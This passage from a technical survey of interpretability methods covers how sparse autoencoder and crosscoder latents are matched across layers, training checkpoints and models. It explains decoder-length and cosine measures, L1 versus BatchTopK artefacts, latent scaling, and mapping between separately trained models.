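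| Contribution at layer 15 | Cosine with (3, 4) | Squared error | Length relative to the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 0 | Falls from 10% to 2.5% |
| (12, 16) | 1 | 225 | Stays at 10% |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 2 | Falls from 10% to 2.5% |

Later layers have left the first contribution unchanged and amplified the second in proportion to the growth of the residual stream. The second therefore has a very large squared error, much larger than that of the third, whose direction has turned by 16 degrees. To compare contributions as shares of the activation, a researcher can first divide each one by the typical activation length at its layer. Squared errors from different pairs of layers are also on different scales, so a single cut-off won't suit all of them.

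A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), returned to cosine similarity. It matches each latent to the one in the other layer whose unit-length decoder vector is most similar, so several latents can share a match.

Cosine similarity is less useful for finding which latents cause others. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M's residual stream after layers 7 and 8, and on the output of layer 8's MLP. They looked for triples in which a latent from the stream after layer 7 and a latent from the MLP output jointly predict a latent in the stream after layer 8. To test a triple, they removed the MLP latent's contribution and measured the change in the later latent's coefficient, divided by that coefficient's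 standard deviation. Rescaling the later latent multiplies the change and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the result doesn't depend on the latent's scale.

Removing the MLP latent had a strong effect, changing the later latent by at least two standard deviations, in 38,125 of 262,735 triples. In 88% of those, neither the earlier stream latent nor the MLP latent had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the later one. A high cosine still made a strong effect more likely. When the MLP latent's cosine with the later latent was at least 0.7, 70% of triples had a strong effect. In a check on Gemma 3 4B, limited to the 30,000 highest-ranked triples, neither cosine reached 0.7 in 54% of the triples with strong effects.

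These results don't show that cosine similarity misses features that persist across layers. A latent for "Paris" might help activate one for "France" without being the same feature, and their decoder vectors needn't be similar.

### Crosscoders

Separate SAEs have to be matched after training, with all the uncertainty that involves. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one code for several layers at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, give each latent i an encoder vector e_{i,ℓ} and a decoder vector d_{i,ℓ} for every layer ℓ. Its coefficient depends on all the layers:

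f_i = ReLU(Σ_ℓ e_{i,ℓ} · x_ℓ + c_i)

The crosscoder then uses the same coefficients to reconstruct each layer's activation:

x_ℓ ≈ b_ℓ + Σ_i f_i d_{i,ℓ}

Training minimises the squared reconstruction errors, summed over the layers, plus the penalty

λ Σ_i f_i · (Σ_ℓ ||d_{i,ℓ}||)

This is the weighted L1 penalty of a single-layer SAE, with the length of the decoder vector replaced by the sum of the lengths of the latent's decoder vectors over all layers. Rescaling a latent still does not change the penalty.

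An alternative is to treat all of a latent's decoder vectors as one long vector and penalise its length. For decoder vectors of lengths 3 and 4 at two layers, the penalty per unit of activation is then √(3² + 4²) = 5, whereas summing the lengths gives 7. A latent with a single decoder vector of length 5 has a penalty of 5 under either rule, so the sum favours latents confined to a few layers more than the alternative does. Lindsey and colleagues recommend the sum for finding layer-specific features. It also makes the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs.

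Each latent has one scale factor for all layers, so doubling its decoder vector at just one layer would spoil that layer's reconstruction. The ratio of its decoder vectors' lengths at two layers is therefore meaningful. Similarly, even if the code is signed, flipping a latent's sign would have to reverse its decoder vectors at every layer, so it couldn't change whether two of them point the same way.

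### Lengths and angles across layers

Researchers usually measure how strongly a feature is present at a layer by the length of its latent's decoder vector there. In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that most latents were strongest at one layer and weaker before and after it. Some faded suddenly, but many had decoder vectors that kept a substantial length across most or all layers.

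Each layer's activations were normalised separately, so these lengths are relative to the size of the activations at that layer. If a contribution keeps its length of 5 while the activations grow from 50 to 200, its normalised length falls from 0.1 to 0.025. The feature appears to fade to a quarter of its strength even though no layer has removed any of it. Growth in the activations could therefore explain some of the fading after the peak.

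The angle between a latent's decoder vectors at two layers shows how much its direction has changed. Most directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even where the decoder vectors stayed long. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the layers do more than pass features along. A crosscoder can follow a feature whose direction drifts because it identifies the feature by the inputs that activate it, whatever its direction.

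Directions found with labels also rotate across layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) computed a difference-in-means direction for various concepts at each layer. The directions at the first and last of the layers where a concept forms had an average cosine similarity of only 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. Some of this rotation may be noise, since the directions are less well defined when a concept is just starting to form.

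### How a change of sign would appear

In a crosscoder, a change of sign appears as a negative cosine between one latent's decoder vectors at two layers. Suppose a latent has decoder vectors (0.6, 0.8) at layer 5 and (−0.6, −0.8) at layer 15, so that it contributes in opposite directions at the two layers. The layers in between must then add (−1.2, −1.6) for each unit of activation, because adding (−0.6, −0.8) would only cancel the feature.

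With a separate non-negative SAE for each layer, the same change would appear as two latents that have opposite directions and are active on the same inputs. Matching latents by cosine similarity would not pair them. Matching by absolute cosine would, but it would also pair unrelated latents that happen to have opposite directions, so the researcher has to check whether the two latents are active together.

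The outputs of two layers can also have a negative cosine because the later layer partly undoes what the earlier one wrote. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that the contributions of neighbouring layers have an average cosine of about −0.2, whereas chance alone would give values much closer to zero. So if an SAE on an MLP's output has a latent opposite to one in the residual stream, the MLP may be erasing that feature, in which case absolute cosine would wrongly count the two latents as copies.

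With labelled data, a reversal between layers makes a probe trained at one layer score below chance at the other. A probe that has lost the signal scores about 50% on a balanced test, whereas one that scores 30% still carries information, because it would score 70% with its answers reversed. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) reports this pattern in probes for canonical and non-canonical Greek word order. The dominant probe coefficients changed sign around layer 22, and probes transferred between late and early layers performed below chance. The labels fix the sign at every layer, so an arbitrary flip can't explain the reversal. But the probes used four distributional features, so the result isn't direct evidence that any residual stream vector reversed.

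### Long decoder vectors and the layers that drive a latent

A latent can have long decoder vectors at many layers and still depend on only one or two of those layers. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight middle layers of four language models. They measured how evenly each latent's decoder lengths are spread across layers by dividing the sum of the lengths by the largest. This ratio, which they call norm coherence, is 1 if only one layer's decoder vector is nonzero and 8 if all eight vectors have the same length.

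They also replaced one layer's activations at a time with zeros and recorded the relative change in each latent's coefficient. A latent's functional coherence is the sum of its eight changes divided by the largest. If the coefficient changes by 80% for one layer, 40% for another, and 5% for each of the other six, the functional coherence is 1.5/0.8 ≈ 1.9. In the standard crosscoder for Pythia-410M, the average norm coherence was above 7, but the average functional coherence was only about 2.

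The gap arises partly because decoder lengths show which layers a latent helps to reconstruct, while the test with zeros shows which layers its coefficient comes from. Because a feature can persist in the residual stream, a latent could detect it at one layer and correctly reconstruct it at all eight. The evenly spread lengths may therefore be correct, but they don't show which layers determine the latent's coefficient.

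Demou and colleagues' version of the crosscoder, the fmxcoder, builds the weights for all layers from shared components and, during training, hides each layer's activations from the encoder with a probability of 5%. Together, these changes roughly doubled functional coherence, to about 4, but the shared components alone didn't raise it. The improvement is unsurprising, because hiding layers trains the latents under much the same conditions as the test.

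The latents with high functional coherence were more meaningful, at least in the examples from Gemma 2 2B:

| Latent | Functional coherence | Norm coherence |
|---|---|---|
| US states and cities | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Words for negative emotions | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Digits | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Closing brackets | 1.0 | 5.5 |

An AI judge also found 3 to 13 times as many latents with a coherent meaning in fmxcoders as in standard crosscoders. But the gains in probing don't seem to come from functional coherence. On Gemma 2 2B, the best single latent for each of six classification tasks had an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 51 in the standard crosscoder, 73 in the full fmxcoder and 82 in the version without hidden layers. That version was also the best at probing on the other three models. Each result comes from a single training run.

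### When one component dominates

A test in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) suggests that when crosscoder latents don't reproduce, the cause may be massive activations rather than differences in scale between layers. Massive activations are extremely large values in a few entries of the residual stream, usually at a few tokens. They can make the first principal component account for most of the variance, for example about 96% in a middle layer of Pythia-1.4B.

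TopK SAEs can build this component in many ways. To reconstruct (1, 0), an SAE can use one latent with that direction and a coefficient of 1, or it can use (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) with coefficients of about 0.83 each, since their second entries cancel. TopK doesn't favor the first solution if both fit within its limit on active latents. An L1 penalty favors it because its coefficients sum to 1 rather than 1.67.

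Different seeds therefore use different latents to build the component, and removing these latents has large effects. In GPT-2, only about 3 of the 50 most important latents had a match in another run with a plain cosine of at least 0.7, whereas 50 latents chosen at random would have about 23 matches. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK raised the share of matched latents in the top 50 from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Delisle and Tan also raised the share to 73% by removing the component before training and adding it back to the reconstruction.

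They then trained TopK crosscoders with 8,192 latents on pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B, using three seeds. One pair consisted of two identical copies of layer 12. In another, they doubled the dominant component in the second copy, creating a mismatch in scale along a single direction. A third used layers 12 and 16. They scaled the two reconstructions either together or separately, and also tried removing the dominant component or a random direction from each input. The table gives the share of the top 50 latents that had a match in another run:

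| Pair of inputs | One output scale | Separate output scales | Dominant component removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 twice | 2.7% | 2.0% | 91.3% | 3.3% |
| Layer 12 twice, component doubled in one copy | 3.7% | 2.0% | 83.0% | 1.3% |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 2.7% | 3.3% | 93.0% | 3.3% |

The top latents reproduced just as badly for the identical copies, which have no difference in scale, as for two layers. Using separate output scales didn't help, but removing the dominant component did. The problem is concentrated among the top-ranked latents, since about 72% of latents across the whole dictionary for layers 12 and 16 had a match with or without the component.

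The component can also distort comparisons of length. If it accounts for 96% of the variance, removing it cuts the root-mean-square length of the centred activations to a fifth of its original value (√0.04 = 0.2). Every other feature then looks five times larger relative to that length, although its contribution hasn't changed. When researchers normalise layers by their typical activation length, a few extreme tokens can therefore determine how strong all the other features appear to be.

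The form of the penalty also affects how many latents seem to belong to one layer. Delisle and Tan called a latent exclusive to a layer if more than 90% of the latent's total decoder length was in that layer. For layers 12 and 16, penalising the sum of the decoder lengths with a weight of 0.001 made 7% of latents exclusive to layer 12 and 21% exclusive to layer 16, but left about 2,700 latents active per token, a third of the dictionary. With a weight of 0.01, about 63 were active, and the exclusive shares fell to 0.02% and 1.1%. TopK crosscoders and those that penalised the length of the combined decoder vector had no exclusive latents.

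## Comparing features across models

A crosscoder can be trained on two models instead of two layers, learning one shared code with a separate decoder vector for each model. Researchers use this for model diffing, to find how the internal features of two models differ. How much they can learn from the decoder vectors depends on whether the two models use the same coordinates.

### Shared and unrelated coordinates

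Fine-tuning starts from an existing model's weights and usually changes them only slightly, so a given vector tends to mean much the same thing before and after. The cosine between a latent's decoder vectors in the two models therefore shows how far fine-tuning has rotated the feature. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared a small Claude model with a fine-tuned version of it. Among latents with similar decoder lengths in both models, the cosines peaked near 1 but ranged down to negative values. They interpret the low cosines as "same features, used differently". In synthetic data, larger rotations of the features between the two models lowered the cosines, which fits this reading.

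Two models trained separately from random weights have no such link. Suppose model B is a copy of model A with the residual stream, and the matrices that use it, rotated by 90 degrees. A's feature (3, 4) then becomes (−4, 3) in B, and the cosine between them is 0. A rotation by 180 degrees gives (−3, −4) and a cosine of −1. A and B behave identically in both cases, so a cosine between the decoder vectors of separately trained models means nothing until someone has worked out how their coordinates correspond.

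The cosine between two models' feature directions can't be computed directly when their activations have different numbers of entries. For example, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared GPT-OSS-20B, whose activations have 2,880 entries, with a DeepSeek model whose activations have 4,096.

### Relative decoder length

A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so researchers often sort latents by length instead. For a base model and a chat model fine-tuned from it, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, define the relative decoder length as

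Δ = ½ · (1 + (||d_chat|| − ||d_base||) / max(||d_chat||, ||d_base||))

Δ compares the lengths of a latent's base and chat decoder vectors. It is 0.5 if the two vectors are equally long, 1 if the base vector is zero, and 0 if the chat vector is zero. Minder and colleagues call a latent shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6, chat-only if it is at least 0.9, and base-only if it is at most 0.1. Rescaling a latent multiplies both lengths by the same factor, so it leaves Δ unchanged.

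The measure does depend on the scale of each model's activations. Suppose a feature makes up 10% of a typical activation in both models, but activations have length 10 in the base model and 20 in the chat model. The decoder lengths are then 1 and 2, and

Δ = ½ · (1 + (2 − 1)/2) = 0.75

This is outside the shared band, although the feature is equally prominent in both models. A 25% difference in activation length is enough to put such a feature at the edge of the band, at 0.6. Minder and colleagues found larger activations in the chat model they studied, which shifted their whole distribution of Δ upwards.

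The remedy is to bring both models to a common scale before training. Jiralerspong and Bricken rescale activations to a median length of √((n₁ + n₂)/2), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of entries in the two models' activations. The median is safer than the mean here because one of their models, Qwen3-8B, had some activations ten times as long as the median, especially at the first token. They also excluded from the loss any activation more than twice as long as the batch's median.

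They use a different formula for relative length, ||d_A|| / (||d_A|| + ||d_B||), which gives 0.67 for lengths of 2 and 1. A cut-off of 0.9 requires one vector to be nine times as long as the other under this formula, but only five times as long under the formula for Δ. Counts of exclusive latents from different papers may therefore not be comparable even when the papers use the same numerical cut-off.

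### How an L1 penalty creates false chat-only latents

If a feature exists only in the chat model, its base decoder vector should shrink to zero. But Minder and colleagues identified two ways a crosscoder with an L1 penalty can also produce a zero-length base vector for a feature that the base model does have.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a small contribution altogether. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the chat activation and 0.5 to the base activation whenever it is present, and the penalty has weight 1. Training then looks for the contributions a and b that minimise

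(1 − a)² + (0.5 − b)² + a + b

The penalty shortens each contribution by 0.5, so the solution is a = 0.5 and b = 0. The true lengths would give Δ = 0.75, but the trained crosscoder gives Δ = 1. The missing 0.5 ends up in the base model's reconstruction error.

Latent decoupling happens when other latents reconstruct the feature in the base model. Suppose both models represent a concept by the same unit vector, and its coefficient on some input is 3. One shared latent has a penalty of 3 · (1 + 1) = 6. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent, both with coefficient 3, have a combined penalty of 3 · (1 + 0) + 3 · (0 + 1) = 6. The reconstruction is also the same, so the loss is the same whether the concept has one shared latent or two separate ones.

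Splitting the concept can also reduce the number of latents in the dictionary. If the concept is active in both models on some inputs and in only one on others, a clear description needs three latents: one shared, one base-only and one chat-only. The L1 crosscoder can reach the same loss with two, one for each model. BatchTopK favours the three-latent description because it needs one active latent instead of two on inputs where the concept is active in both models.

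### Latent scaling

To detect these false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues take a latent's chat decoder vector d and find the multiple of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations. With coefficient f_i and activation y_i on input i, the best multiplier β minimises

Σ ||β f_i d − y_i||²

Expanding the square gives β² ||d||² Σ f_i² − 2β Σ f_i (d · y_i), plus a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives

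β = Σ f_i (d · y_i) / (||d||² Σ f_i²)

For example, let d have length 1 and let the latent have coefficients 2, 1 and 0 on three inputs. If the inner products of d with the chat activations are 2, 1 and 0, then β_chat = (4 + 1)/5 = 1. If the inner products with the base activations are 1, 0.5 and 0, then β_base = (2 + 0.5)/5 = 0.5. The ratio ν = β_base / β_chat is 0.5. A ratio near 0 suggests that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models have it equally.

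To find out why a latent is false, Minder and colleagues compute two ratios. The error ratio uses what the crosscoder fails to reconstruct without that latent. The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstructions. In the shrinkage example, the unexplained contributions are 1 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model, so the error ratio is 0.5. In the decoupling example, both reconstructions fully contain the concept, so the reconstruction ratio is 1. They count a chat-only latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

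The ratio doesn't distinguish a weaker feature from a rarer one. Suppose a latent is active on 100 tokens, always with coefficient 1, and the concept has strength 2 on all of them in the chat model. The ratio is 0.25 whether the base model has the concept at strength 0.5 on all 100 tokens or at strength 2 on only 25 of them.

Rescaling the latent changes β_base and β_chat by the same factor, so it does not change their ratio ν. But a difference in activation scale between the models does affect ν. If the base model's activations are half as long as the chat model's, a fully shared feature has a ν of 0.5 instead of 1.

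The ratio, unlike relative length, depends on sign. If the base model writes −d where the chat model writes d, β_base is negative. Minder and colleagues excluded latents with a negative β_base as probable artefacts, because these latents were weakly active and improved the fit only slightly. In the L1 crosscoder, this removed 46 latents from the reconstruction analysis and one from the error analysis. They report no such latents for BatchTopK, although their list of interpretable BatchTopK latents includes several with slightly negative error ratios, down to −0.10.

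### L1 against BatchTopK

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, each with 73,728 latents and about 100 active per token. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and 1,437 base-only ones, while the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 and 5. Most of the L1 crosscoder's extra chat-only latents were misclassified. The table gives the number of latents with Δ of at least 0.9 and the share of them with a ratio above 0.6, for Gemma and four other pairs of models.

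| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

BatchTopK's error rates are low partly because it finds very few exclusive latents. It found none for the medical and reasoning models, so no errors were possible there. On Gemma, 301 BatchTopK latents had both ratios below 0.2, but only 134 had Δ of at least 0.9, so the cut-off missed at least 167 latents that pass a strict test. The L1 crosscoder had only 13 latents with both ratios below 0.2.

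BatchTopK has its own bias towards shared latents. For example, a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each of two models reduces the total loss by 1.2, more than a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. When Minder and colleagues selected the active latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed their test did not increase.

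They then tested whether the latents matter for behaviour. They added chat-only latents' contributions to the base model's activation, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. For both crosscoders, adding all the latents closed 78% of the gap over the first nine tokens they measured in each response. With BatchTopK, the half of the latents with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%. With L1, the half with the highest Δ did no better than the rest. When they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half worked nearly as well as the top half from BatchTopK. Both crosscoders had therefore learned much the same differences between the models, but decoder length identified them only in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

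The decoder vectors of shared latents mostly pointed the same way in the two models, as expected after fine-tuning. The cosine similarity between a latent's two decoder vectors was above 0.9 for 90% of the shared latents in the L1 crosscoder and 61% in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

### Two models trained separately

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each layer has several alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A dense model uses all its weights on every token. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a five-layer model of each kind from scratch on the same billion tokens of code, scientific text and stories, then trained crosscoders on the output of the third layer.

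Chaudhari and colleagues' first crosscoder classified many latents as shared because their decoder vectors had similar lengths in the two models, but the cosines between those vectors were near 0. They concluded that the crosscoder had overestimated how much the models share. The cosines are weak evidence for that because the models had unrelated coordinates, so even a feature that both represent equally well would usually have a cosine near 0.

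They then adopted a variant from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues that designates some latents as shared in advance. Each shared latent has the same decoder vector in both models and a lower sparsity penalty. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues recommended a penalty 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal one for fine-tuned models. That range gave poor reconstructions here, and a factor of about 0.7 worked better. This may be because a single vector for both models makes sense only if the models share coordinates.

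The variant explained about 87% of the variance when combined with BatchTopK. Chaudhari and colleagues used a wider band for shared latents, from 0.3 to 0.7, and counted 18,940 shared, 3,226 dense-only and 910 mixture-of-experts-only latents. The design forced the latents set aside as shared to have cosines of about 1. The other latents in the shared band generally had low cosines, and a few were close to −1.

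Relative decoder length would be the same in all of these cases, because it ignores direction:

| Dense decoder vector | Mixture-of-experts decoder vector | Relative length | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (3, 4) | 0.5 | 1 |
| (3, 4) | (4, −3) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (3, 4) | (−3, −4) | 0.5 | −1 |

### What a cosine of −1 means

Flipping a latent's sign reverses both of its decoder vectors, so a cosine of −1 between them can't result from an arbitrary choice of sign. The same is true in a crosscoder for several layers.

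It also doesn't show that the two models represent opposite properties. The latent contributes to both reconstructions on the same inputs. If it is active on legal text, legal text corresponds to (3, 4) in one model and (−3, −4) in the other. When one model is fine-tuned from the other, their coordinates are nearly the same, so such a pair would be a real reversal. Between separately trained models, the opposite signs could just reflect how the coordinates happen to be oriented.

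Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, though, because random cosines are practically never close to −1 in high dimensions. Chaudhari and colleagues don't explain these latents, but the latents set aside as shared could produce them. Suppose a feature has the direction (1, 0) in the dense model and (0, 1) in the other. The best single vector for both is the average, (0.5, 0.5), which leaves an error of (0.5, −0.5) in the dense model and (−0.5, 0.5) in the other. These errors have equal length and a cosine of −1, so an ordinary latent that corrects them would have a relative length of 0.5 and look like a shared feature with its sign reversed. If this explanation is right, the latents with cosines near −1 should be active on the same inputs as latents from the set-aside group, which would be easy to check.

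### Crosscoders that reserve latents for each model

Exclusivity measured by relative length is a matter of degree, and latents in a standard crosscoder rarely reach the extremes. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained one with 131,072 latents on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Even among the 500 latents most biased towards Llama, the average relative length was 0.89, so the Llama vector was about eight times as long as the Qwen vector. Among the 500 most biased towards Qwen, the Qwen vector was about five times as long as the Llama vector.

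Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder removes the need for a cut-off. It reserves some latents for each model, for example 5% of the dictionary each, and fixes their decoder vectors for the other model at zero. Differences in activation scale therefore can't move a latent from one group to another. However, because these vectors are set to zero in advance, a zero-length vector is no longer evidence that the other model lacks the feature. In synthetic tests, it found more of the truly exclusive features than a standard crosscoder did, but usually also produced more false positives.

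Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address the opposite situation, in which fine-tuning on a narrow topic changes the model so little that a crosscoder ignores the change. They add a loss for the difference between the fine-tuned activation b and the base activation a:

||(b − a) − Σ f_i (d_i,tuned − d_i,base)||²

The sum leaves out latents reserved for shared features. Subtracting activations makes sense only if the models share coordinates, so the method applies to fine-tuned versions of one model. Subtraction also requires a common scale. If fine-tuning made every activation 10% longer, the difference on every token would be a tenth of the original activation, even if no feature had changed direction or relative strength.

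Reversing a feature does affect this loss. If the decoder vector changes from (3, 4) to (−3, −4), the difference is (−6, −8), which has length 10. But Kassem and colleagues choose which latents to study by relative decoder length, taking the three most extreme for each fine-tuned model. A perfectly reversed feature has a relative length of 0.5, so it would never be selected. Ranking latents by ||d_tuned − d_base|| would detect it, provided that the coefficients are comparable. The latents they chose worked well for steering across ten fine-tuned models, where adding or subtracting them could bring out or suppress the behaviour that fine-tuning had introduced.

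### Decoder length as feature strength during training

Researchers have also applied crosscoders to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B and treated the length of a latent's decoder vector at each checkpoint as the feature's strength there. They rescaled each latent's lengths so that the largest was 1. This removes the latent's own scale, but the resulting curves can't show which of two features is stronger.

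They tested this use of length with linear probes. For each latent and checkpoint, they trained a probe to predict from the checkpoint's activations whether the latent was active. Probe error was lower where the decoder vector was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 across checkpoints. Length is therefore a reasonable guide to when a given feature becomes readable.

A feature vector's length does not indicate its direction, however. Ge and colleagues found that most features turned sharply around training step 1,000 of 143,000, ending up nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. Because so many features turned at about the same time, part of the change may be a rotation of the whole activation space. Fitting a rotation between checkpoints on either side of step 1,000 would help separate that rotation from changes in individual features.

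A decoder vector can also shrink because another latent has started to represent the same feature. Three latents in the largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M responded to long passages of repeated text, each during a different stage of training. Ge and colleagues found three latents with directions close to this feature's in a dictionary of 6,144 latents, and eight in a dictionary of 98,304. If a decoder vector's length falls to zero, the crosscoder may therefore have split the feature over time, much as an L1 crosscoder can split a concept between two models.

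### Correlating activations on the same inputs

Researchers can compare features across two models with unrelated coordinates by training a separate SAE on each, running both models on the same text and correlating the latents' coefficients. If a latent in one model has coefficients 0, 1, 2 and 0 on four inputs and a latent in the other has 0, 10, 20 and 0, their correlation is 1. The correlation does not depend on the scale of the latents or on the scale or orientation of the activations.

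The correlation depends on sign. As with cosine similarity, researchers should use the absolute value for signed codes but not for non-negative ones, where a negative correlation means that the latents tend to be active on different inputs.

Opposite detectors are also harder to recognise when codes are non-negative. If two latents are never active together, and each is active on a fraction p of inputs with coefficient 1, their correlation is −p/(1 − p). This is −1 for p = 0.5 but only about −0.01 for p = 0.01, so it is hard to tell from their correlation whether two rare latents detect opposite things or unrelated ones.

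The coefficients must also come from matching positions in the text, which is a problem if the two models split it into different tokens. One model may tokenize "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken extend the shorter piece until both models have covered the same text, then compare the activations at the last token of each piece. With Llama and Qwen, this worked for 99.2% of 1,000 sample texts.

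Minder and colleagues studied decoupling with a simpler comparison of activations. In their L1 crosscoder, they found 109 pairs, each with one chat-only and one base-only latent, whose decoder vectors had a cosine above 0.9. They counted how often one latent in a pair was strongly active while the other was weak or inactive. About 60% of the pairs were active mainly on different inputs. The two models seem to represent these concepts in the same direction but use them in different contexts, a difference that cosine similarity alone would not reveal. Patil and colleagues found the opposite pattern in SAEs trained with different seeds, whose latents had activation correlations above 0.8 although their directions matched hardly better than chance.

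### Fitting a map between the two spaces

To compare the directions themselves, a researcher can first estimate how one model's coordinates translate into the other's. Let x_i and y_i be the two models' activations on input i, with their means subtracted. The rotation (or reflection) R that minimises Σ ||R x_i − y_i||² comes from the singular value decomposition of the matrix

Σ y_i x_iᵀ = U S Vᵀ

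and is R = UVᵀ. Because left and right singular vectors flip together, R doesn't depend on the signs that the software returns.

Suppose (1, 0) in model A corresponds to (0, 2) in model B, and (0, 1) corresponds to (−2, 0). The fitted R is a rotation by 90 degrees. If A has a feature direction (3, 4) and B has (−8, 6), their raw cosine is 0. Rotating A's vector gives (−4, 3), which has a cosine of 1 with B's. The lengths still differ in scale, at 5 and 10, because a rotation doesn't change length.

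An unrestricted linear map T can also stretch the space, and here it would turn (3, 4) into exactly (−8, 6). It also works for models whose activations have different numbers of entries. But it generally transforms encoder and decoder vectors differently. A decoder vector d becomes Td, whereas an encoder vector e becomes (T⁻¹)ᵀe if T is invertible, so that its inner product with the activations stays the same. A rotation transforms both in the same way.

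Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map between Llama and Qwen to test whether apparently exclusive latents were exclusive to one model. They steered one model with each latent's decoder vector and the other with the mapped version. An AI judge rated the similarity of the two models' texts from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus this rating. They sampled 500 latents from each group and kept those that were active, interpretable and useful for steering. Scores for the dedicated latents clustered at 5, the maximum. Two other groups contained the standard crosscoder's 500 most extreme latents for each model. Many of these scored 1, meaning the mapped vector had the same effect in the other model. Even very unequal decoder lengths are therefore unreliable evidence that a feature is exclusive.

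The shared latents can also translate a vector from one model to another. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a vector that makes Llama sycophantic, found the shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors were closest to it, and averaged those latents' Qwen decoder vectors, weighted by cosine. Even the closest latent had a cosine of only 0.38 with the original vector, but the translated vector also made Qwen sycophantic. This result is also a check on sign, because a vector with the wrong sign should have made Qwen less sycophantic.

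A poor map can produce a high exclusivity score. A map trained to minimise squared error shrinks directions it can't predict well. If it shortens a steering vector to a fifth of its proper length, steering may hardly change the second model's behaviour, even though that model has the feature. Restoring the length before steering would avoid this.

The features that scored 5 included one for American exceptionalism in Llama and one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions in Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that Llama may still encode information about those positions. The score means only that they found no direction in Llama with a similar effect on its output.
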